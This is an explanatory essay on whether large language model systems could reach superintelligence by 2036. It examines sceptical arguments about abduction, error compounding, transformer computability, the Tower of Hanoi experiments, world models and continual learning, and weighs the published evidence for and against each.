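# Could large language models reach superintelligence within a decade? The case against, and how strong it is

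## The sceptical argument and the systems it is about

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and that developers usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on models of this kind. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. The heads of OpenAI and Meta, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, have predicted that it will arrive in the coming years, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*

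Many people doubt that large language models can reach superintelligence. A common argument is that a superintelligence would have to pose questions, develop solutions, test them and find new analogies, and that current language models cannot do these things, so they will not become superintelligent by 2036. The strength of this argument depends heavily on what its terms mean.

### Superintelligence, human-level AI and narrow skill

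The best-known definition of superintelligence, quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. A superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This requires breadth as well as a large margin over humans. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, but neither can do anything else. Bostrom calls such programs "domain-specific" superintelligence.

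Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a lower bar than superintelligence. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use AGI to mean a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. They define superintelligence as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would finish in perhaps a tenth of the time. They concede that a system that only reached expert level across a broad range of tasks would arguably also be a form of superintelligence.

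Other scales define the top level differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reviews the scale that Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023, in which "superhuman" means better than 100% of individual humans and a separate label marks a system as narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that generality comes in degrees, and proposed five levels of it. The objection matters in practice because current AI is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. A forecast that fails on the DeepMind definition might succeed on a looser one, so a sceptic and an opponent can both be right if they haven't agreed on a definition.

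### How developers build and run a language model

Current language models use the transformer, a neural network design from 2017. A large model contains hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The network takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage. The developer feeds the network a vast body of mostly human text. At each position the network assigns a probability p to the token that follows, and the training program computes a penalty of −log p. The penalty is about 0.1 if the network gave the right token a 90% chance, and about 4.6 if the chance was 1%. The program then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. Over trillions of tokens the network learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning, since all of these help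 with prediction.

At this point, a network can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. So people rate or compare its answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer. According to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the publication Transformer, this training mostly gets the model to present what it has already stored in a form people like.

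Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) adds trial and error. The model attempts tasks with checkable answers, such as programming problems or proofs. A program marks each attempt, and training strengthens whatever behaviour led to the correct ones. Much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding comes from this stage, though most of what models know still comes from pretraining. Once training ends, the weights stay the same whatever users type.

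A current model usually writes a chain of thought, which is intermediate text on the way to an answer. Each token it writes becomes part of its own input, so it can use earlier results in later steps. Models now produce long chains of reasoning, then review and extend them. *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recalls that people used to say LLMs think only in a single pass and cannot reason at length, a claim that lasted only a few years.

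Developers also connect models to search engines, proof checkers, files that serve as memory, and computers for running programs. They run many copies at once, some proposing ideas and others criticising them. The whole assembly is called an LLM system. Genewein and colleagues give examples from 2026. One system moved a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and another ran tournaments between hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs.

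### What a model cannot do and a system can

A claim that LLMs cannot do something can be true of a bare language model but false of a system built around it. A bare model can write a computer program and predict its output, sometimes wrongly, but it cannot run the program. A system with access to a computer can run it and give the model the real output. A bare model also keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, while a system that saves notes and rereads them keeps quite a lot, though more clumsily than a person who has learned something.

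Sceptics often rely on this difference without mentioning it. The blogger Lunt distinguishes "deep thinking", which discovers new insights, from "shallow thinking", which applies existing ones. Lunt's example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing millions of games against itself. Lunt estimates that playing a game with the trained program takes 10 to 100 billion times less computing than training it did, because the discoveries are already in the weights. A language model in use resembles the trained program, so Lunt concludes that it is basically incapable of deep thinking.

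Lunt then concedes that a model using its chain of thought as a scratchpad could in theory learn chess from nothing by playing out games in text and writing down what it learned from each, though this would take an absurd amount of time and money. That concession makes the claim about price, which changes over time, rather than about what is possible.

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs the startup Unreasonable Labs, makes a similar case in Transformer's article. Cao argues that a trained LLM can recombine what it has stored, but its fixed weights keep it from generating truly new ideas on its own. Cao's remedy is to couple LLMs to a symbolic procedure. That combination is still an LLM system, so the argument applies only to LLMs used alone.

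A forecast about superintelligence should assess systems, because systems are what companies deploy. Genewein and colleagues also think a single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies working in parallel.

### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence requires the abilities to pose questions, develop solutions, test them and find new analogies.
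2. Current language model architectures lack these abilities.
3. Nothing will make good the lack by 2036.
4. Therefore language models will not be superintelligent by 2036.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Most published scepticism concerns the claim that current architectures lack the abilities, and each source tends to address only part of that claim. An article in ACM Queue from the GPT-4 period found models unable to ask and answer "Why?" and "How?". heise online's *On the limits of large language models and the unattainability of AGI* contrasts training on a fixed set of texts with the way humans explore, form hypotheses and test them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Science News' *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding*, singles out the human ability to apply concepts to new situations by analogy.

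The premise about 2036 gets much less attention, although the conclusion's date depends on it. Lunt does address it, and guesses that deep thinking on arbitrary problems would need at least a million times the computing power behind GPT-4.5, but calls the guess very rough. Reaching that level would take about 17 years if available computing power grew 2.25-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues count better algorithms as well as more and faster chips, and estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, which would bring a millionfold increase in six years. Neither figure is very reliable by itself, but the gap between them shows how much a ten-year forecast can depend on what is counted. A new design could also make the premise false without any growth in computing power.

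### The four abilities in one experiment

The four abilities sound vague without an example. In 1943 the biologists Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück published an experiment that involved all four. It concerned bacteria that survive attack by a virus and pass their resistance on to their descendants.

Posing a question means identifying something unexplained and stating it so that evidence could settle it. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, recount how Luria and Delbrück compared two explanations for why some bacteria resist a virus. Either contact with the virus causes the resistance, or a few bacteria have already mutated by chance and the virus kills the rest.

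Finding an analogy means recognising in one subject a structure familiar from another. In February 1943, according to the National Library of Medicine, Luria was watching a colleague play a slot machine. Most plays return nothing and a few return a jackpot, and Luria realised that random mutations should produce resistant bacteria in the same lopsided way. In his autobiography, quoted in Harvard University's *Velvet Stamp*, he calls this "an exciting moment" and says he left the party he was at as soon as he could.

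Developing a solution means building a candidate answer in enough detail that it has consequences. For example, if bacteria become resistant to a virus through mutations that happen as they multiply, a cell that mutates with d doublings still to come leaves up to 2^d resistant descendants. That is up to 1,024 with ten doublings left, and up to 4 with two left. The number of survivors should therefore differ enormously between separate cultures, depending on when the first mutation happened. If the virus caused the resistance, every cell would have the same small chance of acquiring it at the end, and the numbers would differ only by ordinary sampling variation.

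Testing rival answers means making an observation whose result would differ between them. *Origins of the Luria - Delbruck Experiment*, from Memorial University, reproduces Luria's description of one such test. He exposed ten samples of a single culture to the virus, did the same with samples from ten different cultures, and compared the spread. Samples from one culture gave variances of 15, 27 and 3.8 in three experiments, while samples from separate cultures gave variances from 40.8 to 3,498. The larger variance between cultures showed that the mutations had occurred before exposure to the virus.

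Luria did not show all four abilities unaided, so it would be odd to demand that a bare language model do so. He had the analogy and ran the first experiments, then wrote to Delbrück, who worked out the theory. Luck also helped. Greenspan and Kukan point out that the strain of bacteria happened to lack a working CRISPR-Cas defence, an immune mechanism that could have obscured the result.

The example also shows that the abilities can be defined in two ways, by their results (a good question, a test that decides it) or by the process in a human mind that leads to them. Luciano Floridi and colleagues define them by the process. They argue, as summarised in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026), that the training text already contains the products of human reasoning, so a model can produce plausible hypotheses without the kind of inference that first led to them, and has only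 an "abductive appearance".

That may be true, but superintelligence is defined only by performance, so it is unclear why it would need the human process at all. The premise that superintelligence requires the four abilities is nearly true by definition if the abilities are defined by their results, but doubtful if they are defined by the process behind them. The argument is invalid if it defines them by results in that premise and by process in the next one.

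### Three readings of "cannot"

The claim that current models lack these abilities might mean that they cannot have them in principle, that they do not have them today, or that they have them but not reliably. Different evidence is relevant to each of these interpretations.

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes the clearest case for impossibility. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of inference, following the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case, induction extracts a rule from many cases, and abduction invents an explanation for a surprising result. Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of abduction.

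Zahavy's evidence is a reconstruction of how Einstein arrived at general relativity. Experiments had confirmed the equality of inertial and gravitational mass to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly, a small shift in Mercury's orbit, seemed to be caused by the pull of an undiscovered planet. A machine that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. On this account, Einstein got further by imagining physical experience. Zahavy allows that a model supplied with Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory.

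One real counterexample is enough to refute a claim of impossibility, and Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, offers a candidate. A model saw a figure from a paper on gravitational waves, proposed that the mathematical structure at its centre was equivalent to one that astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, then verified the match. Balani and Panda also note that Max Planck's quantum hypothesis of 1900 needed no imagined bodily experience, so a lack of embodiment cannot be what rules abduction out.

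They then propose their own barrier, arguing that being wrong has no physical consequences for a model with fixed weights, so nothing forces it to abandon a bad rule. This argument applies to models in use, because errors do change the weights during training.

*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tests part of the dispute. Its problems include constraints that rule out the obvious answer and leave exactly one correct structure, apart from the names of its parts. Several models rejected the obvious answer and found the correct one. However, they were given the constraints, and the harder half of Zahavy's challenge is whether they could have proposed them. By November, *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) described the limit claimed in January in *LLMs can't jump* as still under debate, because laboratories had confirmed selected predictions from hypotheses that Google's Co-Scientist system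 generated.

The claim that an ability is absent today is more modest. Only a demonstration by an existing system, not a theoretical argument, can refute it. In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel (2026) fairly complains that such demonstrations are hard to check, because outsiders cannot search the training data to see whether a finding is new, models change before anyone can repeat the result, and reports leave out both the transcripts of human help and the failed attempts.

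Sceptics also need evidence for their claims. Lunt proposes a good test, in which a model would have to master randomly generated games that no human has played, but declines to run it because the failure seems obvious. Claims that models lack an ability also become outdated quickly. Williams (2026) reports in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and others have since verified it independently. Nobody can now say that LLM systems do not develop solutions to hard problems. But a human posed that question, in 1859, so the proof does not show that these systems can pose such questions themselves.

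Unreliability is the hardest of the three charges to dismiss, and no single success or blunder can settle it. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that even a very capable system may fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that excellence at one kind of task is little evidence of ability at others. Settling the matter would take a success rate over many new problems. One such test is a benchmark by Sun and Saparov, cited by Balani and Panda, in which models must give the simplest correct explanation of some observations. The models do reasonably well in simple artificial worlds and much worse as the worlds grow more complex.

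A system can also be much more reliable than the model it uses. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in a hundred tries, and the system includes a verifier (anything that can tell whether an answer is right). If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, and the verifier can pick out the right answer. Without a verifier, the same 300 tries still produce about three right answers on average, but the system has no way to tell them from the wrong ones.

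### Why "possible" does not mean "soon"

Farmer notes that a single documented episode can refute a universal "cannot", but it does not establish how common or dependable the ability is, or how far the model managed without human help. To reach superintelligence before 2036, models would still have to make the ability reliable, extend it from fields with good verifiers to virtually every field, and raise it from the level of a competent expert to far beyond that of the best experts.

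Williams, a philosopher who leans towards scepticism, bases a position on that gap. People who expect superintelligence within a few years make claims about the direction of progress and also about its speed and scale. A responsible sceptic, in Williams's sense, accepts the direction and does not assume that human thought involves anything a machine could not replicate, but still expects progress to be slower and the results more uneven than enthusiasts predict. Such a sceptic can give up the premise that current architectures lack the four abilities and keep the conclusion about 2036, but must then defend that conclusion with evidence about rates of progress. Williams thinks there are good arguments of that kind but knows of no decisive one.

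## Whether the architecture rules it out

If the design of language models ruled out superintelligence, their rate of progress wouldn't matter to this question. Sceptics have looked for such an obstacle in the way models generate text, the limits on what a transformer can compute, the lack of an internal model of the world, and weights that stay fixed after training. Most of these arguments start from something true of bare models, but people dispute how much of it still holds once a model can write out its reasoning, check its work and keep notes.

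### One token at a time

Language models are autoregressive, which means that they produce each token on the basis of the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text x of T tokens is therefore a product:

p(x) = ∏ p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1)), with t running from 1 to T

Large language models factorise the probability of a text into the probability of each token given the tokens before it. By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over texts can be written this way, including one that yields only correct proofs, so the factorisation alone does not rule out any distribution.

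The best-known objection is that errors accumulate as a model generates an answer. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a New York University seminar in September 2025 that autoregressive models are "doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, and errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. LeCun thinks this can't be fixed without a major redesign.

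Suppose e is 0.001 and the answer runs to 10,000 tokens. The chance of a correct answer is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. Now suppose the system catches and repairs 99% of its errors. Then only one token in 100,000 is left with an uncorrected error, and the chance of a correct answer rises to 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%.

The argument depends most on the assumption that errors are permanent. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists this along with the assumptions that the error rate is the same at every position and that errors are independent. LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). But dropping independence alone would not show that long answers can be reliable. A model can write a false step, correct it and still reach the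 right answer, so the e in the formula has to count only errors that are never corrected. That rate could be far lower than the overall error rate.

Repairing a fixed share of errors does not change the shape of the curve, though. With 99% repaired, an answer of a million tokens is back to a 0.005% chance of being correct. The curve flattens only if the system can still recover from old errors. Miranda suggests modelling this as a process with two states, on track and off track. If a system slips with probability 0.001 at each step and recovers with probability 0.05, it spends 0.05/(0.05 + 0.001), or about 98%, of its time on track however long it runs. Miranda proposes testing which model fits systems that work with a proof checker, but reports no measurements.

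In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue that some tokens carry more risk of error than others. They cite evidence that only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend much on distant context, and they attribute most of the risk to these key tokens. An answer with 50 key tokens and a 1% error rate on each would be right about 60% of the time, whatever its length. But if key tokens make up a constant 9% of the text, their number grows with length and accuracy still decays exponentially, only more slowly. Arbuzov and colleagues predict slower-than-exponential decay, which requires the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the text. They conjecture that it does but have not measured it.

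Some evidence favours LeCun. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and the knowledge for a long task, so they only had to carry it out. The models, including larger ones, became more likely to make mistakes once their own earlier mistakes were in the context. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a formula for the same effect. The failure rate at step t is roughly q(1 + c)^(t−1), where q is the rate when the history contains no errors and c is the influence of past errors. If q and c are both 0.001, the failure rate is about 2.7 times as high after a thousand steps. That would be worse than the constant rate LeCun assumes, although nobody has fitted the formula to data.

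However, Sinha and colleagues also found that the effect shrinks when models write out their reasoning before answering. Small gains in accuracy per step also greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. At a 1% error rate per step, a model has an even chance of completing about 70 steps without a mistake. At 0.1%, it has the same chance of completing about 700. The formula shows that long tasks need error correction, as they do when humans perform them. This need would be a serious obstacle in fields where mistakes are hard to notice, but how hard they are to notice depends on the field as well as the architecture.

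### What a transformer can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass involves the same number of successive stages whether the input is ten tokens or ten thousand. Each layer processes all positions in parallel. This works well for tasks such as finding which of two words occurs more often, but much less well for long chains of dependent steps, such as tracking a ball under one of five cups through a thousand swaps.

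*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the theorems that make this precise. Under realistic assumptions about numerical precision, a single pass can solve only problems in TC0, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve. Computer scientists believe TC0 is much smaller than PTIME, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the input, but nobody has proved that the two classes differ.

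A chain of thought changes the picture, because each new token means another pass through the layers. How much it adds depends on its length:

| Tokens of reasoning for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Only problems solvable in quadratic time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in PTIME |
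| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can solve |

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with an unlimited tape for storage, and it can carry out any algorithm. The proof of the last result shows how a transformer can imitate one. Each new token records the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved in one step. The network adds up the past moves to get the machine's current position on the tape, then finds the symbol there by looking up what the machine wrote the last time it was in that position. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) contains a related theorem: a chain of T tokens is enough to work through any circuit with T gates, if T is polynomial in the length of the input.

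The bottom row of the table needs qualifying because many of the proofs use a different transformer for each input length, or let numerical precision grow with length. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that one fixed transformer with finite precision cannot do arithmetic on inputs of unlimited length, even with a chain of thought. Its codes for position in the text eventually repeat, and tiny attention weights round down to zero.

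They also prove that an agent built from such transformers can imitate any Turing machine. The agent runs in a loop in which one module chooses the next operation, another carries it out, and simple tools write the result to an external memory. Qiao and colleagues tried this on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operators, using tools that fetched and stored numbers but did no arithmetic. At 30 operators, the agent beat the same model working alone by 18 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. On short expressions it sometimes did no better or did worse, since each extra call is another chance to fail. The models were small, but the experiment is a clear example of a limit that applies to a model and not to the system around it.

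None of this shows that training will find the right weights. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, who proved several of the results in the table, warn in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) that a model may not be able to learn a computation even if it can represent it. According to *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), theorists have still done much less work on learning than on representation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that practical transformers operate "far inside" the theoretical boundary. So the theorems show that transformers can in principle carry out long sequential reasoning, but they are not evidence that any actual model does it well.

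Some sceptics appeal to a more general limit. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually halt. If such a decider existed, a program could run it on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicted. So there are questions no language model can answer correctly. But the proof applies to every computer, and to human brains too if they are computable. If they are not, we would expect some sign that people can decide such cases. Yet a program that searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture halts only if the conjecture is false, and mathematicians cannot tell by inspection whether it will. Superintelligence only has to be much better than humans, so a limit that applies to both does not rule it out.

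### The "Novelty Horizon"

The halting problem appears in a recent attempt at a formal case against language models. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, argue that a model cannot reliably do a task if any of three conditions holds:

1. The task requires an output outside the convex hull of the training data.
2. It requires causal reasoning that is not in the correlations the model has learned.
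3. It concerns information that first appeared after the training data ends.

They claim that neither larger models nor better prompts can get past this horizon.

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains those points and the straight line between any two points in the region. For the numbers 1 and 3, it includes 2 but not 4. Applying the idea to texts requires turning them into points, and Kimuya and colleagues don't say how. Whether a task falls outside the hull could depend entirely on that choice. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and LeCun himself argued that in more than about 100 dimensions, new examples almost never fall inside the hull of the training set, even though neural networks routinely handle such examples well.

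Kimuya and colleagues support the first condition by saying that a language model is a statistical interpolator and cannot extrapolate, but this assumes what they set out to show. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped to find is a problem for their argument whether or not it was inside the hull of the training data. If it was inside, the hull contains solutions to some of the hardest problems in mathematics, and being confined to it is not much of a limit. If it was outside, a system built on a language model has extrapolated.

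The condition about dates applies to any reasoner without access to news, and a system with a search engine has that access. The condition about causal reasoning is more interesting, but whether models learn causal structure is an empirical question.

Kimuya and colleagues also asked a model of the GPT-5.2 class to produce data for a short circuit with diodes that clamp the voltage, then compared the results with real measurements. The model wrote a simulation script, once from basic parameters and once with the full experimental procedure. In the real data, voltage and current each had their own measurement noise, so they deviated from the law that connects them by about 0.006 ohms. The script computed one from the other, so they deviated by only about 10^−17 ohms, which is rounding error. With the full procedure, the simulated voltages all stayed below 0.3 volts and missed the nonlinear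 behaviour the experiment was about.

These are real failures, and a good reason not to use a language model to fabricate data, but they do not establish a limit on discovery. A physicist who had never touched the circuit would also struggle to invent its noise, and would measure it instead. The study included no human comparison. Kimuya and colleagues accept that a model connected to a physics simulator could do better, but say that it would no longer be "a pure LLM". They also require anyone who claims that a future model has crossed the horizon to show that its architecture has changed, not just that its benchmark scores have improved. This requirement protects the thesis from most of the evidence that could count against it.

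### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Apple researchers made the most widely discussed experimental case in June 2025, using puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. In that puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. This takes 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles that number, but the method stays the same.

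*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that when the Apple team asked reasoning models to list every move in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, accuracy collapsed at seven or eight disks. The models had not run out of space. Eight disks need 255 moves, and the first wrong move typically came after about 40. Ten disks need about 1,000, and it came within the first 100 or so. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the lead researchers, told the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that even giving the models the algorithm did not help. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus concluded that the chances of such models reaching AGI seem "truly remote".

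The collapse was steeper than LeCun's formula would predict. Marcus puts Claude's accuracy at a little under 80% with seven disks and almost zero with eight. The eighth disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which would only square the accuracy, to around 60%, if errors were independent and equally likely at each move. Errors therefore became more likely as the task grew, perhaps because earlier mistakes led to later ones, an effect Sinha and colleagues found.

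Critics answered that the test measured the ability to write out a long list rather than the ability to solve a problem. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Alex Lawsen and a listed co-author, the model Claude Opus, reports very high accuracy in preliminary testing when several models were asked for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. This shows that the models had the algorithm, but not that they could have discovered it, since, as Marcus notes, code for the puzzle is all over the web.

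*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that Apple's tests also included some puzzles with no solution. But a Spanish team that repeated key experiments again found a sharp drop in performance beyond moderate complexity, though it disputed Apple's interpretation, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Marcus acknowledges that many people fail the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with eight disks, but argues that a machine should combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability, which is a fair demand of a superintelligence.

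In November 2025 a system called MAKER solved the puzzle with 20 disks in 1,048,575 moves, without an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without special training in reasoning. Each call to the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned one move and the new position. The system kept sampling answers to each step until one was ahead by three votes. It threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these tended to be wrong.

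If each answer is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong answers agree, the right answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, which gives the whole run a 99.9% chance of success. Without voting, the chance would be less than 1 in 10^455. The margin needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per step.

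Voting fails if the model makes the same mistake every time. It rarely did here. In two runs over the same 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times, though one step of the full run took 18 rounds of voting. A more important limitation is that Meyerson and colleagues supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. MAKER shows that errors need not accumulate in a system made of language models if someone knows how to break the task into pieces that the model usually gets right, which is rarely the case in research and invention.

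*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes these failures to attention that is too imprecise when the context contains many similar tokens. Its formula matches the observed error rates on several tasks, including some for which the models had the algorithm. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the optimal strategy and separates errors in choosing a move from errors in updating the position. If these explanations are right, the collapse happened because the models lost track of information while carrying out the steps.

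In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) argues that models can explain a procedure yet fail to follow it because next-word training gives them no mechanism for letting their explanations guide what they do. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, explained perfectly how to compare decimals, then stated that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Zhang argues that this gap will persist at any scale without a new architecture. But Zhang explicitly leaves tools and written reasoning out of the analysis and describes them as workarounds. For a forecast, a workaround is as good as a fix if it is reliable and inexpensive to run. Much of the follow-up work also uses older models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which extends the tests to nine families of puzzles, includes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025.

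### Do language models have world models?

Another argument is that language models learn patterns in text without learning how the physical world works. Kimuya and colleagues write that a language model can learn that the words "it falls" often follow "the ball is dropped", but cannot simulate gravity. In a debate reported by The Decoder, LeCun said that language models have superhuman knowledge in text form but lack a fundamental understanding of physical reality. Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, replied that simple training goals can produce complex mechanisms, and pointed to internal circuits for mathematics that nobody had programmed.

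A world model is an internal representation that lets a system predict what follows from events and actions. Kenneth Li and colleagues looked for one in a small transformer (*Emergent World Representations*, 2023). They trained it on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no information about the rules or the board. It learned to make legal moves more than 99.9% of the time. They then trained a second network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the transformer's internal activity, and the probe was right about 98% of the time.

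A probe can find information that a model never uses, so the researchers also changed the transformer's internal activity to represent a different board. Its moves changed to fit the new board, even when no real game could have produced it. At least in this case, learning to predict sequences of moves had produced a model of the board, which the network relied on to choose its moves.

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) reported a different result. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models almost always gave valid directions, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from those directions included streets that do not exist, some of which passed over other streets. Closing 1% of the streets cut one model's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

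Othello has 64 squares and simple rules, while Manhattan has thousands of junctions that no rule generates. The training data also mattered. Vafa and colleagues found that transformers trained on random Othello games formed a much more coherent model of the game than those trained on championship games, probably because random play covers far more of the possible positions. So learning to predict can produce a genuine world model, but good predictions do not guarantee one, and the gaps lead to errors in unusual situations. That is a problem for a system meant to make discoveries, which involve such situations. However, both experiments used small models trained on a single kind of data, so neither settles how good the largest systems' world models are.

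ARC-AGI-3, a test closer to current systems, puts them into video games whose rules they have to work out. At least two people without special training have solved each game. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how two models from earlier in 2026 went wrong. Opus 4.7 settled on a theory of the game too early and stuck to it confidently. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, and in one game correctly identified a mirror effect, but it kept suggesting that the game might be Tetris, Frogger or Pong and never turned the right idea into a plan. Both models formed hypotheses about an unfamiliar world, so the ability was present but unreliable. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

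The physical world is harder than a video game, but progress there has been quick. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, a model for controlling robots. In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's robotics models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. A sceptic could object that a model specialised for robots is not just a language model, and that a production line is very predictable.

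*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, avoids the first objection. It gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. A system with no usable model of physical space would not succeed that often, though this is far from human dexterity and a simulation leaves out much of what makes real objects difficult. The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models learn only which words go together, but it fits well with the view that their grasp of the physical world is still patchy. LeCun proposes training a different kind of network directly on video and other sensory data.

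### Fixed weights and continual learning

A language model's weights do not change as it is used, whereas a person who works in a new field for a year gets better at it. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, calls neural networks "static function approximators" and concludes that they can never amount to general intelligence. This conclusion does not follow from the weights being fixed. The circuits in a computer's processor are fixed too, but the computer can still run programs that learn, because its memory changes.

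Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a better argument, which is that a model cannot acquire continual learning by imitating people. Continual learning means lasting learning from experience after deployment. What someone writes after a year of study depends on how that year changed their brain. A model trained on such writing can learn what beginners and experts typically say. But to imitate a person who goes on to understand something entirely new, it would have to reproduce the effects of a long process of learning without any change to its network. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to get the results of learning is to run a learning algorithm, as training does.

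Qiao and colleagues proved that a fixed transformer with an external memory can in principle carry out any algorithm, including learning algorithms. But this could take too many resources to be practical, as in Lunt's example of a model that learns chess by playing games in its own notes. Byrnes's argument is therefore best read as a claim about what is practical, and there are three substitutes for continual learning to weigh against it.

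A long context lets a model pick up a new notation, an unfamiliar codebase or the rules of a game without any change to its weights. Kimuya and colleagues describe the context window as a hard limit of typically 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, but some models already accepted a million in 2025. However, one crucial observation can get lost in a very long context. Qiao and colleagues prove that in a transformer with L layers, the effect of changing a single earlier token shrinks at least as fast as (ln n)^(L−1)/n once the context length n is large enough. The finding that models repeat the pattern of their own mistakes is also more worrying for a system that keeps its whole history in its context.

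Written memory avoids some of this, because an agent can start again with a clean context and read only the notes it needs. Notes work well for facts, decisions and procedures, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as a mathematician's sense of which approach is promising. People write notes too, but they also have the trained intuition that makes the notes useful.

Retraining can build that kind of intuition. Developers regularly train new versions with newer data and more practice on difficult tasks. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is important here because it goes beyond imitation. Retraining is not continual learning, since it takes a separate round of training, but whatever the model learns in that round is available to every copy at once, which is not possible in any human profession.

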